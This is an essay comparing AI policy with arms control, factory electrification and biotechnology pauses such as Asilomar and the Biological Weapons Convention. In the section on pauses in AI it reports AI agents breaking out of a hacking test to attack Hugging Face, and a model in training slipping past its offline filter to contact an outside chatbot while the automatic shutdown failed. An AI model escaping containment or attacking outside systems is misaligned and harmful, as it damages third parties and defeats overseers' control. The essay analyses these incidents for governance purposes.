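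Ferguson therefore wants a relaxation of tension like the détente Washington and Moscow reached in the 1970s. The two countries would use their joint dominance of advanced AI to keep Mythos-level models from spreading, as the superpowers once did with nuclear weapons. American companies would have to make a binding agreement to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public. He adds that the United States already spends more on interest than on defence and can't afford an unlimited race.

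The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan when it was behind in nuclear weapons, and would not discuss limits on its weapons until it had caught up. Ferguson acknowledges that this history is a difficulty for his argument, but replies that China should want to talk now because it is behind and vulnerable. Stalin was also behind and vulnerable in 1946, and chose to build a bomb. Ferguson could answer that China has more to lose from a cyberattack today than the Soviet Union had from a handful of bombs then, but nuclear history gives more support to Boudreaux and colleagues, who expect agreement only after both sides feel exposed.

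The atomic monopoly is also an imperfect match. It lasted four years and belonged to a government. Anthropic estimated that others would match Mythos within six to 18 months, and Ferguson (2026) says in *AIpocalypse Now* that OpenAI may have done so already. A lead that short gives China less reason to attack Taiwan, since it would lose little by waiting a year unless the next model restored the American lead. But a monopoly held by several competing companies is harder to bargain away than Truman's. Ferguson reports that when the companies began to talk of slowing down in September, David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, accused Amodei and Altman of wanting to form a cartel. A binding agreement to withhold models would invite the same accusation.

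In October Ferguson wrote about the subject again with Schmidt, one of the three people who proposed "mutual assured AI malfunction", and the researcher Lisa Klaassen. According to Huxiu's *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026), a Chinese account of their *Foreign Affairs* article, they suggest an agreement to restrict models that exceed certain limits in areas such as cyberattack and biological design, with conditions for release. They admit that supervising the agreement would be difficult.

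How hard an agreement is to verify depends on what it forbids. If the two governments promise not to let anyone publish the weights of the most dangerous models, each can see at once when the other breaks its word, because the weights will be public. This part of Ferguson's plan is the most like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which also let the strongest countries keep what they had. If the governments promise not to build or use such models in secret, each would need access to the other's data centres, and probably to its companies' code, to check. Ferguson says Xi fears that an American model will be used in secret, and a ban on publishing weights would do little to calm that fear.

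## Will AI spread and shift power the way electricity did?

People who think AI is too general to resemble a nuclear weapon often compare it to electricity. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, popularized the phrase "AI is the new electricity" in a 2017 speech. By January 2020, a Google search for it returned about 37,000 results, according to Ding and Dafoe's *Engines of Power* (2021).

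The comparison between AI and electricity can be a claim about speed or about power. The first claim is that AI will take decades to spread because electricity took about forty years to make factories much more productive. The second is that countries gain more from using a technology like electricity widely than from inventing it, so a government should care more about the adoption of AI than about having the best model. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, AI might spread in five years and still benefit most the countries that use it widely.

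### Why factories gained so little at first

In most nineteenth-century American factories, a single steam engine or water wheel drove all the machines. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes how this worked. The engine turned long metal shafts hung from the ceiling of each floor, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The shafts turned all day, even when only a few machines were in use. If the engine broke, the whole factory could stop. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, whether or not that suited the order of the work.

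Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a factory probably first used it to drive machinery a year later. Owners initially replaced only the engine. In 1895 a visiting professor found two electric motors in the basement of a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, near the engines they had replaced. One motor drove 1,200 looms and the other 500, through the same kind of shafts and belts as before. The mill now had cheap power from a dam upriver, but the layout of the weavers' floor had not changed.

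Later, factories gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. The big change was "unit drive", which put a motor on every machine and made the shafts unnecessary. Owners could then build single-storey factories with lighter walls, arrange machines in the order of the work, and close one department without stopping the others. David and Wright explain in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999) that few owners did so before the 1920s because they would have had to scrap plants that still worked.

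| Year | Electric motors' share of the power driving factory machines | Output per hour of work (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1889 | About 0.3% | 127 |
| 1899 | Just under 5% | 146 |
| 1919 | 55% | 187 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 |

Output per hour rose by 28% in the twenty years to 1919 and by 72% in the next ten. Electric motors already supplied more than half the power in 1919, so buying them had not been enough to produce the faster growth. David and Wright also found that total factor productivity (output relative to labour and capital combined) grew faster in the 1920s than in the previous decade in 13 of the 14 main branches of manufacturing.

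The economic historian Paul David had used this story to explain why, as the economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987, one could see computers everywhere except in the productivity statistics. *Computer And Dynamo* (David, 1989) argued that the change from one industrial system to another takes a long time and depends on its particular history.

People who apply the story to AI often miss that second point, that the forty years depended partly on economic conditions. David and Wright say that electrification gained momentum only after 1914–17, when regional utilities cut their prices in real terms. Mass immigration from Europe also ended, and by the early 1920s industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to other prices, than ten years before. This gave employers a new reason to save labour, and a good climate for investment let them build new plants that did so. David estimates that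 only about half of the speed-up in the 1920s was linked to electric motors.

Adoption alone doesn't guarantee the gains. German factories went from 20% electric power in 1907 to 76% in 1933, roughly the American pace, but Ding and Dafoe cite research finding that they used the new systems less efficiently than American ones and stayed less productive.

The factory history gives governments a reason to help organisations change how they work, as well as buy technology. A subsidy for AI subscriptions could have much the same result as the motors in the Taftville basement. The history is also a reason not to write off a technology because its early gains are small. How long AI will take to produce larger gains depends on what organisations have to redesign, as factories had to redesign their buildings, and this differs a lot between industries. A software company can change its procedures in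 months, but a hospital has to deal with patient records, legal liability and staff who can't stop work during the redesign.

### Electricity in war

Ding and Dafoe study how general-purpose technologies affect armed forces. Most studies of military innovation look at a particular weapon, such as the aircraft carrier, but electricity improved hundreds of things a little, from searchlights and telephones to the aiming of guns. It also helped civilian factories mass-produce weapons. Britain had 154 military aircraft at the start of the First World War and was building 30,000 a year by the end.

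Electricity's military effects also came late. By 1914 about half of Britain's battle fleet could fire its guns together from one electric trigger, but the first air force with a full set of radio equipment was Germany's, in 1938. Radar, which depends on a property of radio waves discovered in 1888, became important only in the Second World War. Concerns about status caused some of the delay. The American navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to adopt it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority on their own ships.

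Few people foresaw which military uses of electricity would matter. Writers in popular magazines expected electric rays that would destroy armies. Bradley Fiske, a naval officer with more than 130 inventions, pushed harder than almost anyone for an electrified navy, yet wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". Ding and Dafoe think that the current attention to autonomous weapons may be a similar mistake, and that AI will do more for logistics, intelligence and communications.

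Ding and Dafoe's most important claim is that armed forces depend on civilian industry to make use of a general-purpose technology. Other scholars expect such technologies to narrow military gaps, because private companies sell them to everyone. Ding and Dafoe reply that owning electrical equipment is very different from running an electrified army. Before 1914, the Russian military paid for electrical research, trained specialists and bought more electricity than any other customer in the country. But Russia had no leading electrical companies, and the war cut off its foreign suppliers. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two Russian armies had only 25 telephones. The Germans could listen to Russian marching orders and took about 100,000 prisoners.

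Russia was poorer than Britain in many ways, but general backwardness doesn't fully explain why it lagged. Ding and Dafoe test this explanation by looking at submarines, a new technology of the same period with few civilian uses. If backwardness were the whole explanation, Russia should have lagged as badly in submarines, but it did much better. It had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war, and its best types matched foreign ones.

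This test is clever but not very clean. Russian submarines relied on German engines, so they too suffered from weak industry at home. A small fleet is also hard to compare with a whole army's communications. The Russian defeat at Tannenberg had other causes, including poor coordination between the two Russian commanders. Ding and Dafoe themselves warn against generalising too far from a single case.

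They also estimate that the same delay, counted from the machine learning advances of the early 2010s, would put AI's full military effect around the 2050s. But their evidence shows that a single application can matter long before the wider transformation is complete. In 1917, when most armed forces were still decades away from full electrification, British codebreakers read a German telegram offering Mexico an alliance, which helped bring the United States into the war. A model that is very good at finding security flaws could likewise decide a conflict before most armed forces have adopted AI widely.

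### Who gains when a technology spreads?

Ding's 2024 book extends the argument from armies to economies. According to his university's summary, the Elliott School's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he examines why some states were better than others at adopting new technologies on a large scale. He argues against the more common view that a country rises by dominating the most exciting new industries and collecting the profits.

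Ding's cases come from three industrial revolutions. Around 1800, France had better schools for elite engineers, but Britain had many more mechanics who could build and repair iron machinery. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, but it was the United States that overtook Britain. Ding attributes this to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through American industry, and to the large number of mechanical engineers who knew how to use them.

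The third case is the most relevant to AI. In the 1980s Japan led in semiconductors and consumer electronics, and many Americans expected it to become the leading economic power. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* summarises Ding's explanation of why it didn't. American companies outside the computer industry made better use of computers because American universities had trained a broad base of programmers and computer scientists.

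Ding calls the institutions behind such a base "skill infrastructure". It includes universities, technical colleges, and the professional standards that turn a discovery into a routine an average engineer can follow. In *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review for the International Monetary Fund, Wellisz (2024) infers from this that governments should train large numbers of people in engineering skills and help the whole economy adopt AI, because no country can keep a general-purpose technology to itself.

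Ding thought the United States was better placed than China to spread AI through its economy. ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers* reports his finding that China is much worse at spreading technology than people tend to assume. Kyle Chan says Chinese policymakers care more about using AI throughout the economy than about reaching AGI first. If he is right, they may have drawn the same lesson as Ding about which goal matters more, though they may not be able to achieve it.

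Three cases are a small sample, and each country's rise or decline also had other causes. Japan's long stagnation began with a collapse in share and property prices around 1990, which had little to do with its supply of programmers. An era's general-purpose technology is also much easier to identify afterwards. In 1985 a Japanese official could reasonably have thought that making chips mattered more than teaching people to program. Still, Ding's account, unlike the rival view, explains how a country could lead the most celebrated industry of its time and gain less from it than its customers did.

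### "AI as Normal Technology"

*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the fullest case that AI will spread gradually. By "normal" they mean that AI will remain a tool under human control, and they reject the picture of it as a separate, superintelligent species. They don't mean that AI is minor, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

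Their argument about speed depends on separating invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from a review on the legal website Jotwell, training a new language model is invention, turning it into a better tool for legal research is innovation, and persuading law firms in general to use it is diffusion. Progress at one stage doesn't ensure progress at the next. In slides for the World Bank that share the essay's title, Narayanan adds that testing a model doesn't show whether a product built on it is useful. A model may do well on a bar exam, for example, and still be little help to a lawyer who has to check every citation.

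The last stage can also go only as fast as people and institutions learn what a tool is good for, reorganise their work and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Regulators slow it further where mistakes can kill, as in medicine, usually for good reason. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the economic effects to take decades, as they did with factory electrification. They want governments to concentrate on resilience, meaning the ability to absorb many kinds of harm, and they oppose trying to keep powerful models in a few hands.

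Five months later, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) clarified the thesis without retreating from it. They wrote that readers who took the disappointing reception of OpenAI's GPT-5 as support for the thesis had probably misunderstood it, since it doesn't depend on how good any one model is. By the same reasoning, an impressive new model wouldn't refute it.

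Narayanan and Kapoor also denied that "normal" means predictable. They pointed out that AI companions had surprised most observers, while widely expected harms such as election manipulation had not appeared. Fiske's mistake about radio is a similar case. But if social effects are so hard to foresee, it is also hard to be confident that they will take decades.

The blogger oliviahelens suggests in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may explain its readership, but it has no bearing on whether the argument is correct. Judging that requires evidence about prices, use and productivity.

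### The evidence up to late 2026

AI is getting cheaper far faster than electricity did. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, measured the lowest price at which any model could reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That price fell by a factor of 13 a year, which means it halved about every three months. They estimate that this is 54 times the rate at which electricity got cheaper in the century up to 1973. If that figure compares rates of exponential decline, the price of electricity halved about every fifteen years.

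Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025), from the research group MIT FutureTech, estimates that prices fall by a factor of five to ten a year. It cites one earlier study that found falls by factors of 10 to 1,000 a year, depending on the level of performance, and another that found a factor of 24.5 on one mathematics test and 3.2 on another. All of these estimates track the price of answering test questions. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, the reader Nils Lehr asked how much of the decline was due to investors covering AI companies' losses. Another reader argued that the cost of finished work, including retries and human checking, was probably falling much more slowly. Even so, a fall by a factor of three a year would be far faster than any price decline in the history of electricity.

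Falling prices remove only one of the obstacles that David and Wright describe. Expensive power held back electrification, and cheaper AI should spread sooner. But electrification was delayed mainly because factories already had working plants, and cheaper electricity didn't change their layout. AI also has an advantage here, since it reaches customers over existing networks and runs on computers they already own.

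Counting everyone who has tried AI can overstate how much people use it. In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor cited an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. Use has grown since. In the September 2026 study *AI in Science*, Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 American and British scientists, of whom nearly half used AI every day. On average they thought it saved them almost seven hours a week.

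Those laboratories then ran into a problem similar to the factories'. AI had sped up the thinking and writing but not the experiments, so work piled up at the next stage. The list of untested ideas grew for about 41% of the scientists and shrank for about 25%. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that physical research will advance proportionally less than digital research for the rest of the decade, though it adds that people will have strong reasons to clear the bottlenecks. The scientists also estimated their own time savings, which people often judge poorly.

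The models themselves still fall short in some jobs. In November 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six leading models real tasks from its own office. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that none met the group's standard for employees, not even the two that lead its capabilities index. One employer's tasks are a small sample, but the result supports Narayanan's point that high test scores and useful work are different things.

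AI's effect on the whole economy is small so far. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, published in November 2026, the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effects of the stock market boom. Most of the money spent on building them went on imports. These figures cover the effect of spending on AI, which would occur even if nobody used the data centres. Furman called the signs that AI was making workers more productive "debatable and not large".

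Furman's finding is consistent with gradual diffusion, but also with the alternative, because both predict small gains at this stage. Someone who looked only at American productivity figures in 1919 would not have foreseen the surge that began almost immediately afterwards. A more informative measure would be how soon individual companies see large gains after they reorganise around AI. If that takes two years instead of twenty, the national figures could change quickly once many companies have begun reorganising.

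### AI that helps to build AI

The main way the comparison with electricity may fail is that AI can do some of the research needed to improve AI. Electricity helped engineers improve motors indirectly, through better tools and longer working hours, but people still had to do the research.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. However, Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models, and work "led" by Claude can still involve a lot of human help.

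AI's share of the work also differs from how much it speeds the work up. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, the research would take 74% of the original time, making it about 1.35 times as fast. At a share of 90%, it would be ten times as fast. Real projects are messier, since people can use the time they save to attempt more, and a shortage of compute can delay every part of the work. But the calculation shows why early increases in AI's share may speed up research much less than later ones.

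Google DeepMind was more cautious in an October report. AI wrote most of its production code, but the company reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, and its internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed the unusual strength of one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more compute and to investment in the organisation. Yet in an interview at the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. The report deserves more weight because it rests on measurements, but the two accounts came only weeks apart, and outsiders can't yet tell which describes the company better.

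Faster research would mostly speed up invention. A better model doesn't by itself change a hospital's rules or build a power station, so Narayanan and Kapoor can accept rapid progress in research and still expect AI to spread slowly. Their argument is weaker where AI can do the work of adoption. Electric motors couldn't redesign a factory, but an AI agent may be able to connect a company's old databases, write new procedures and train staff. The limit would then be how soon managers are willing to hand over this work, and competition could lead them to do so much sooner.

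Ding's theory says that a country needs many engineers who can adapt a new technology to thousands of uses. But if AI can do much of that engineering, a country could rent the skills, and the supply of chips and electricity might matter more than the number of graduates. Someone would still need to know what a particular dairy or shipyard requires, but the advantage Ding found in the United States of the 1980s, its large number of programmers, could be much smaller by 2030.

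An AI company can also use its models on its own research without waiting for anyone else to adopt them. If the resulting lead is self-reinforcing, as some supporters of the AI race expect, being first would matter in a way it never did for electricity. Some evidence suggests that leads are short. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that open models small enough to run on a consumer's graphics chip trailed the best models by a year or less. But a year's lead would matter much more if research were several times as fast.

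### What still holds if AI spreads quickly

The policies that people draw from electricity depend on its slowness to different degrees.

| Policy | Does it survive fast diffusion? |
|---|---|
| Help organisations to redesign their work around AI | Yes, and the help is needed sooner |
| Set common technical standards so that small firms can adopt AI safely | Yes, though slow standards bodies may be overtaken |
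| Build up civilian industry so that the armed forces can draw on it | Yes |
| Train a large number of AI engineers | Partly, since AI may do some of their work before they graduate |
| Treat the race for the best model as secondary | Only if rivals can still catch up |
| Rely on decades of gradual adjustment in jobs and regulation | No |

Ding's advice about adoption holds up best because it doesn't depend on how quickly AI spreads. A country gains little from AI if its firms, schools and ministries can't use it. If AI spread faster than electricity did, armed forces would still need civilian suppliers and staff who understood the systems, and they would have less time to test what they bought.

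Training needs the most revision. A four-year degree suited to the AI of its first year might be out of date by graduation. Short courses for people who already know a trade are safer, because a nurse or an electrician who learns to direct and check an AI system contributes knowledge that the system may lack. General engineering education would keep some value for the same reason, but a government shouldn't count on the number of graduates to determine how well it competes with China.

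Neglecting the frontier is riskier. If rivals keep catching up within a year, a government can let others pay for the most expensive models and concentrate on using them well. But if AI begins to accelerate AI research, that government could end up dependent on a foreign supplier for its economy and defence. Studying electricity can't settle which will happen. The government would do better to track how much AI speeds up work at the leading laboratories and whether the gap between their models and the next best is growing.

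The comparison with electricity supports waiting less than any other policy. American workers and managers had a generation to adapt to electric motors, and a regulator who saw a problem in 1900 could take ten years to deal with it. If AI spreads in five years, unemployment insurance, liability rules and tests for dangerous systems have to be in place before the productivity figures show a clear effect. Many of these measures would be worth having even if AI spread slowly, and in that case a government that adopted them early would mainly have paid for them sooner than it needed to.

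## What does the history of biotechnology show about restraint in AI?

People who think AI developers could hold back take most of their examples from biotechnology. They cite it on whether scientists can pause their own work, whether states will keep a ban that nobody can check, and whether funders and suppliers can keep a dangerous capability away from people who would misuse it. The record differs on each question, so citing biotechnology in general isn't much use. Vermeer's case for the genetic engineering model, for example, concerns only scientists' rules for their own work.

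### The recombinant DNA pause

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. DNA joined from different organisms is called recombinant. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi 2025) reports that when Mertz mentioned the plan at a summer course, her instructor, Robert Pollack, contacted Berg and insisted that the experiment stop, because bacteria carrying a cancer gene might escape and spread among people. Berg saw no real danger at first, but Mertz dropped the project. Berg lectured on his work in Sicily that summer, and he recalls in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* that about eighty people stayed up until midnight arguing over the hazards.

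Two years later John Morrow, another of Berg's students, worked with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer to put frog DNA into bacteria, which copied it, and the danger no longer seemed remote. In July 1974 eleven scientists, including Berg, Cohen and Boyer, published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to hold off on two types of experiment. According to *Trust in Science*, one type would give bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other would join DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself. Several signatories were giving up experiments they could have done themselves.

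In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide how the work could restart. They sorted experiments by estimated risk and matched them to four levels of physical containment, which *CRISPR as agent* calls the meeting's most significant outcome. The lowest level required little more than good laboratory practice, and the highest required sealed rooms like those used for the deadliest germs. The scientists also proposed using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory, and they postponed the most dangerous experiments.

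The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this advice into guidelines in 1976. Any institution that took NIH money had to follow them. Private companies didn't have to, but *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) reports that they did so anyway. As the experiments went on without harming anyone, the NIH relaxed many of the rules, starting in 1978.

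Several conditions made restraint easier in biotechnology. The people who could do the experiments mostly knew one another. They depended on public money, so a funder could enforce what they had agreed. The hazard was physical and could be contained in a sealed room, and at first nobody had a product to sell. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* found only six historical cases at all similar to AI, including Asilomar. According to the paper, self-governance efforts are more likely when the risk is obvious, the field is small, journals and respected scientists support them, and the government looks ready to step in.

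### Was Asilomar a success?

On the fiftieth anniversary, the microbiologists Imperiale and Casadevall called it "a remarkable success story". Scientists stopped promising experiments before any harm occurred, the NIH gave their advice some force, and the rules changed as evidence came in. The research went on to produce human insulin, vaccines and pest-resistant crops.

Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, adds that regulation helped business. Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some recombinant DNA work for several months in 1976 and then passed its own safety ordinance. Greater Boston now has the densest cluster of biotechnology companies in the world, and Scheffler argues that the debates and rules of those years enabled the industry to operate there, possibly because companies knew in advance what the city would allow. If this is right, a pause may do a field little harm and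 earn it trust that it needs later.

Yi's account of the same years is much less flattering. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Berg knew about the effort while helping to organise the conference. Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976 to sell products made with the technique. Once several groups were competing to clone the insulin gene, one at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the new rules by using a DNA carrier that the NIH hadn't yet certified.

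Critics also object to what the conference left out. Participants discussed containment but set aside wider ethical and social questions, and few of the people the technology might affect were there. One scientist who attended later complained that the conference "did little or nothing" about the effect of big business on universities and society. The experts weren't neutral about technical risk either. Quartz reports that Berg noticed they admitted the dangers of other people's experiments but not of their own. A sceptic can fairly say that the scientists gave up a few months' work, kept politicians out, and became less careful once there was money to be made.

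Katja Grace studied the episode for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, and interviewed Berg and his fellow organiser David Baltimore. Her conclusions, which MIRI (2015) summarises, support parts of both accounts. The conference seems to have improved laboratory safety in general, and it plausibly averted regulation. She didn't try to settle whether averting regulation was good, which depends on whether this kind of science is better left unregulated. She also found that the dangers that prompted the conference were fairly immediate but turned out to be "effectively nonexistent". Experts still disagree about whether the scientists should have known this.

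Because the bacteria were harmless, nobody learned whether the containment would have worked. Asilomar is good evidence that a field can pause research for some months over a suspected danger, but not that rules written by scientists prevent disasters.

The two accounts also rely on different years. The moratorium held in 1974 and 1975, when nobody was close to a product, and the breach came in 1977, when researchers were close to producing insulin. Both accounts can therefore be right, and commercial pressure is the first condition to check for AI.

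### Pauses in AI

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had held its own AI conference at Asilomar six years earlier, published an open letter. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It cited human cloning and other work in biology as proof that society could pause a technology. More than 30,000 people signed, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not, and no leading company paused. Elon Musk, who signed, registered a new AI company the same month.

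OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026 for two reasons. In July, its agents broke out of an internal test of their hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 August, reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. The pause covered the company's latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI used the time to tighten its security and extend its monitoring, and said the monitoring would add roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

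On 20 September, a model in training found a gap in the filter meant to keep it offline and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a research question. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours. The August procedures had told staff to pause suspicious activity unless they could rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes.

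IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI then extended the halt to all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further. Work resumed on 1 October, eleven days after the escape, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). In November, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that frontier training now has no live internet access and that a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

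| | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Open letter, 2023 | OpenAI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason | Harm that planned experiments might do | Harm that future models might do | Incidents involving its own models, and Astra's hacking ability |
| Work to stop | Two types of experiment | Training anything more powerful than GPT-4 | Some work on its own most capable models |
| Who stopped | Laboratories in many countries | No leading company | One company |
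| Who decided when to restart | A conference, then the NIH | Nobody had to | OpenAI |

A company that halts after its own accident acts much like an airline that grounds its planes to repair a fault. It has good reason to stop alone, because the fault is in its own systems and it can start again once it has fixed them. A moratorium is for a danger that anyone in the field might cause, so no single laboratory can end the danger by fixing its own systems, and a laboratory that keeps to the moratorium loses ground to any that doesn't. OpenAI's pauses are evidence that a company under heavy commercial pressure will accept a delay of days or weeks to deal with a specific failure, but they are little guide to whether rivals would stop together for months over something that hasn't happened yet.

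It is also hard to tell how much of a sacrifice the pauses were. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI describes stopping its most capable models as a competitive sacrifice. But *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that the company was short of computing capacity in September and had frozen new sign-ups for its $200 subscription. OpenAI may therefore have had other uses for the idle training machines.

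The closest precedent in biology for one laboratory's restraint came at Stanford in 1971, before any moratorium. The laboratory gave up an experiment, and within two years others had done a similar one. Cohen and Boyer got the patents on the method, rather than Mertz, who had worked in the laboratory that held back. She had other reasons for leaving the field, but the episode fits OpenAI's argument that a laboratory holding back alone can fall behind.

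### Why a joint pause is harder for companies

Altman told staff in September that he was considering a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies. The field is small enough for such a pause, since only a handful of companies build frontier models, fewer than the laboratories that could splice DNA in 1974. The other conditions are mostly missing. These companies are privately funded, so no agency can enforce an agreement by withholding grants. Containment also failed at OpenAI a month after the company strengthened it.

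Biologists who agreed to stop an experiment also didn't have to worry about competition law, but TechSpot reports that Altman's support for Amodei's call to slow down has helped to trigger an antitrust lawsuit. At Asilomar, one scientist warned that doing nothing would bring public anger and legislation. AI companies have less to fear from Washington at present. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that, after OpenAI's September pause, President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". OpenAI has concluded that companies can't exercise restraint alone, and its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for collective action among laboratories together with government measures that change their incentives.

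A joint pause also needs a definition of what has to stop. In 1974 a biologist could tell from the letter whether her experiment was on the list, but "more powerful than GPT-4" was much vaguer. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Jakub Pachocki proposed common limits that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor their models better. He suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and expects important new abilities to appear when its logarithm falls to between about 0.68 and 0.7.

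David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out a problem with comparing companies' models by log-perplexity, which is a model's average surprise per token. Tokens are the words or pieces of words into which a model divides text, and Anthropic's models divide text into more of them than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-word passage equally well, each with a total surprise of 1,000 units. If the first divides the passage into 1,300 tokens, it scores 1,000 ÷ 1,300, or about 0.77. If the second divides it into 1,600 tokens, it scores about 0.63. A limit at 0.68 would stop the second company and let the first continue, even though their models predict the passage equally well.

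Dividing by the number of letters instead of tokens would fix this. The companies would also have to agree on a test passage that none of their models had seen in training. These problems can be solved, and Pachocki allowed for measurements other than perplexity. But the biologists didn't need a shared measurement, because they listed specific experiments.

### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in March 1975, a month after the Asilomar conference. It forbids its 188 member states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. Because the ban depends on purpose, a laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. The treaty provides for no inspectors, partly because biological weapons programmes are hard to identify. A state that suspects another of breaking the treaty can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet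 Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union joined the treaty and expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like a civilian drug company. The programme employed tens of thousands of people to work with diseases such as anthrax, smallpox and plague. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

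Outsiders struggled to prove otherwise. The American biologist Matthew Meselson found the meat story plausible in the 1980s. He changed his mind only after 1992, when his team could work in the city and found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military site on the same day. By then a Soviet scientist had defected and described Biopreparat to the British, and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, had admitted that the programme existed. Members of the treaty had also exchanged yearly declarations about their research from 1987, but the Soviet declarations had left out the weapons.

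Imperiale and Casadevall are more positive about the treaty. They note that there is no documented case of one state attacking another with a biological agent in the fifty years since it took effect. The treaty may deserve only part of the credit for this achievement. President Nixon gave up American biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed, when the United States already had nuclear weapons and its generals doubted that germs were reliable on a battlefield. A state can more easily keep a promise not to build weapons it has little use for. Armed forces and companies want AI very much, so an unverified promise to limit it would be harder to keep.

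AI shares the features that made the ban on biological weapons hard to verify. A fermenter can grow vaccine or anthrax, and a model that finds security flaws can help people repair or exploit them. Trained models can also run in small facilities, and the knowledge behind them spreads easily.

Training a frontier model is different, because inspectors can look for the large data centres it needs and governments have some control over the chips. But a data centre's size alone doesn't reveal what it is used for. Inspectors would have had the same problem with a Soviet plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, which could produce anthrax by the ton. A satellite could photograph the plant's buildings but couldn't show what was in the tanks.

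An AI treaty that banned only harmful purposes would repeat the main weakness of the Biological Weapons Convention. A limit on the compute used in one training run would be easier to check, because inspectors could measure compute. The limit would still miss small facilities, and better algorithms would gradually weaken it.

Condon reports that Trump and President Xi agreed in September 2026 to share information on AI dangers and to coordinate on safety. Such an exchange requires less of both countries than a ban, and could be useful even if they distrust each other. But as with the biological declarations, each government sees only what the other sends and cannot tell what is missing.

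### Rules tied to research money

Governments can sometimes avoid the problem of secret programmes by controlling what researchers need. Gain-of-function research gives a germ new abilities, usually to learn how it might become more dangerous naturally. In 2011, two teams, in the Netherlands and the United States, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Researchers in the field announced a 60-day pause in January 2012 and extended it to about a year.

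In October 2014 the American government stopped funding new experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause also covered some useful work, including efforts to breed mice that could catch MERS so that researchers could test treatments, and the NIH had to make exceptions. The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with case-by-case review. In May 2025 Trump ordered a new suspension until officials had written stricter rules, and asked them to find a way to regulate research that had no federal funding.

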